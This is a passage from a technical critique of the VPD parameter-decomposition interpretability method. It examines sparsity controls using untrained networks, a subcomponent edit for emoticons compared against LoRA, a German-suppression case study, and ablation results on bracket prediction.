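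Comparing trained and untrained models at equal error can also be misleading. An untrained language model usually gives nearly the same probability to every token, whatever the text, so removing all its weights might hardly change its predictions. VPD's main run ended with an error of 0.24 under random ablations. If removing all the untrained model's weights causes a smaller error than that, a decomposition with an L0 of zero would be at least as accurate as VPD's. A fairer measure would divide each model's error by the error from removing all its weights, which would put the models on the same scale. Researchers could also scale up the random weights until the untrained model's predictions vary as much as the trained model's.

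If shuffled networks needed about as few subcomponents as the trained one at the same relative error, the low L0 would mainly reflect the text and the objective. If they needed many more, the way training arranged the weights would have to be part of the explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues used a related control, a random-weight GPT-2, for sparse autoencoders, but they compared how stable the features were, not how many each input needed.

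If all five VPD runs had a much lower L0 than any shuffled network, the claim that the model uses its subcomponents sparsely would be stronger. The runs could still yield different subcomponents, so this result would not establish that any of them are the model's true parts.

### Editing as evidence

Goodfire also cites the emoticon edit, writing that such edits demonstrate "that VPD identifies real computational machinery within models". Here is the edit in full. The original subcomponent has write vector U and read vector V, and û is the direction that makes the model predict the letter "o":

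```
W'  =  W  -  (U + α û) Vᵀ
```

For an activation x, the edit changes the matrix's output by −(U + αû) times V·x, where α is the strength of the edit. At the start of an emoticon V·x is negative, so the two minus signs cancel and the model becomes more likely to predict "o". Where V·x is close to zero, the edit has almost no effect.

The precision of the edit therefore depends on V, which must respond to the start of an emoticon and to little else. A random direction would not work, so the edit does reveal something about the model. But the same formula works for any suitable V, whether or not it comes from a decomposition. If another run found a different read vector that gave similar values on real text, the edit would work about equally well with it. A direction found by training a simple classifier to recognise emoticons might also work. A successful edit is evidence that the subcomponent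 can be used to change this behaviour separately from others, but not that it is one of the model's true parts.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the edit more cautiously than the summary does. They call the experiment very preliminary and say they cherry-picked the example because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that dealt only with emoticons. They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that adds small trained matrices to a model. With 10 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the edit on the surrounding text but more on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects on both.

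Their measure of success also favours the chosen subcomponent. They averaged the edited model's probability of "o" over the tokens where that subcomponent is active, and they built the LoRA training examples around tokens where it is causally important. If one of the other five emoticon subcomponents handles some emoticons alone, the edit could miss those without lowering its score. An independent list of emoticons would better test whether the subcomponent controls the whole behaviour.

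A later case study from 2026 used the same decomposition to damage the model's ability to predict German. The experimenter fine-tuned one number, the factor multiplying a subcomponent labelled as German. With about four German tokens of training data, this reduced German predictions to chance while raising the cross-entropy on English by less than 0.1. LoRA needed 32 tokens for a comparable result. But a great deal of text, including German, had already gone into the decomposition, and the experimenter had used labels based on that text to choose the subcomponent.

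The side effects are more informative about modularity. The experimenter first adjusted 16 subcomponents, most of which had labels about foreign languages in general, and this often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian as well. Adjusting only the German subcomponent was more selective. It left French and Spanish almost untouched, although nothing in the training objective protected them. It still damaged Italian, and a closer look suggested that the subcomponent also responds to Italian and that its label was therefore too narrow.

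The best setting also reversed the subcomponent's sign instead of removing it. VPD's training uses only multipliers between 0 and 1, so the ablation test doesn't establish what a negative multiplier will do. The experimenter had to check the edit separately by measuring its effects on other languages and on code.

Removing subcomponents is a more direct test of separate change. In the bracket example, Bushnaq and colleagues removed two subcomponents from the original model, alone and together:

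| Removed from the model | Probability of the closing bracket |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| The subcomponent in the last layer | 0.158 |
| The subcomponent in the layer before it | 0.243 |
| Both | 0.046 |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The first removal divides the odds of the bracket by about 6.4 and the second by about 3.8. If the two effects were independent, these factors would multiply, and removing both would give a probability of about 0.048, very close to the measured 0.046. The lost probability went mainly to other delimiters, so the model still predicted that something would close but no longer reliably predicted which kind. This result is what we would expect if the two subcomponents could be changed separately, but it comes from only one prompt, and the match may be partly luck because the earlier subcomponent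 also feeds into the later one.

Other subcomponents are much less separable. In the attention output matrix of the last layer, removing all but one of the subcomponents in the bracket's graph lowers the probability only from 0.547 to 0.498, but removing the remaining one essentially destroys the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this subcomponent mainly sets the typical size of the activations, which many later computations depend on.
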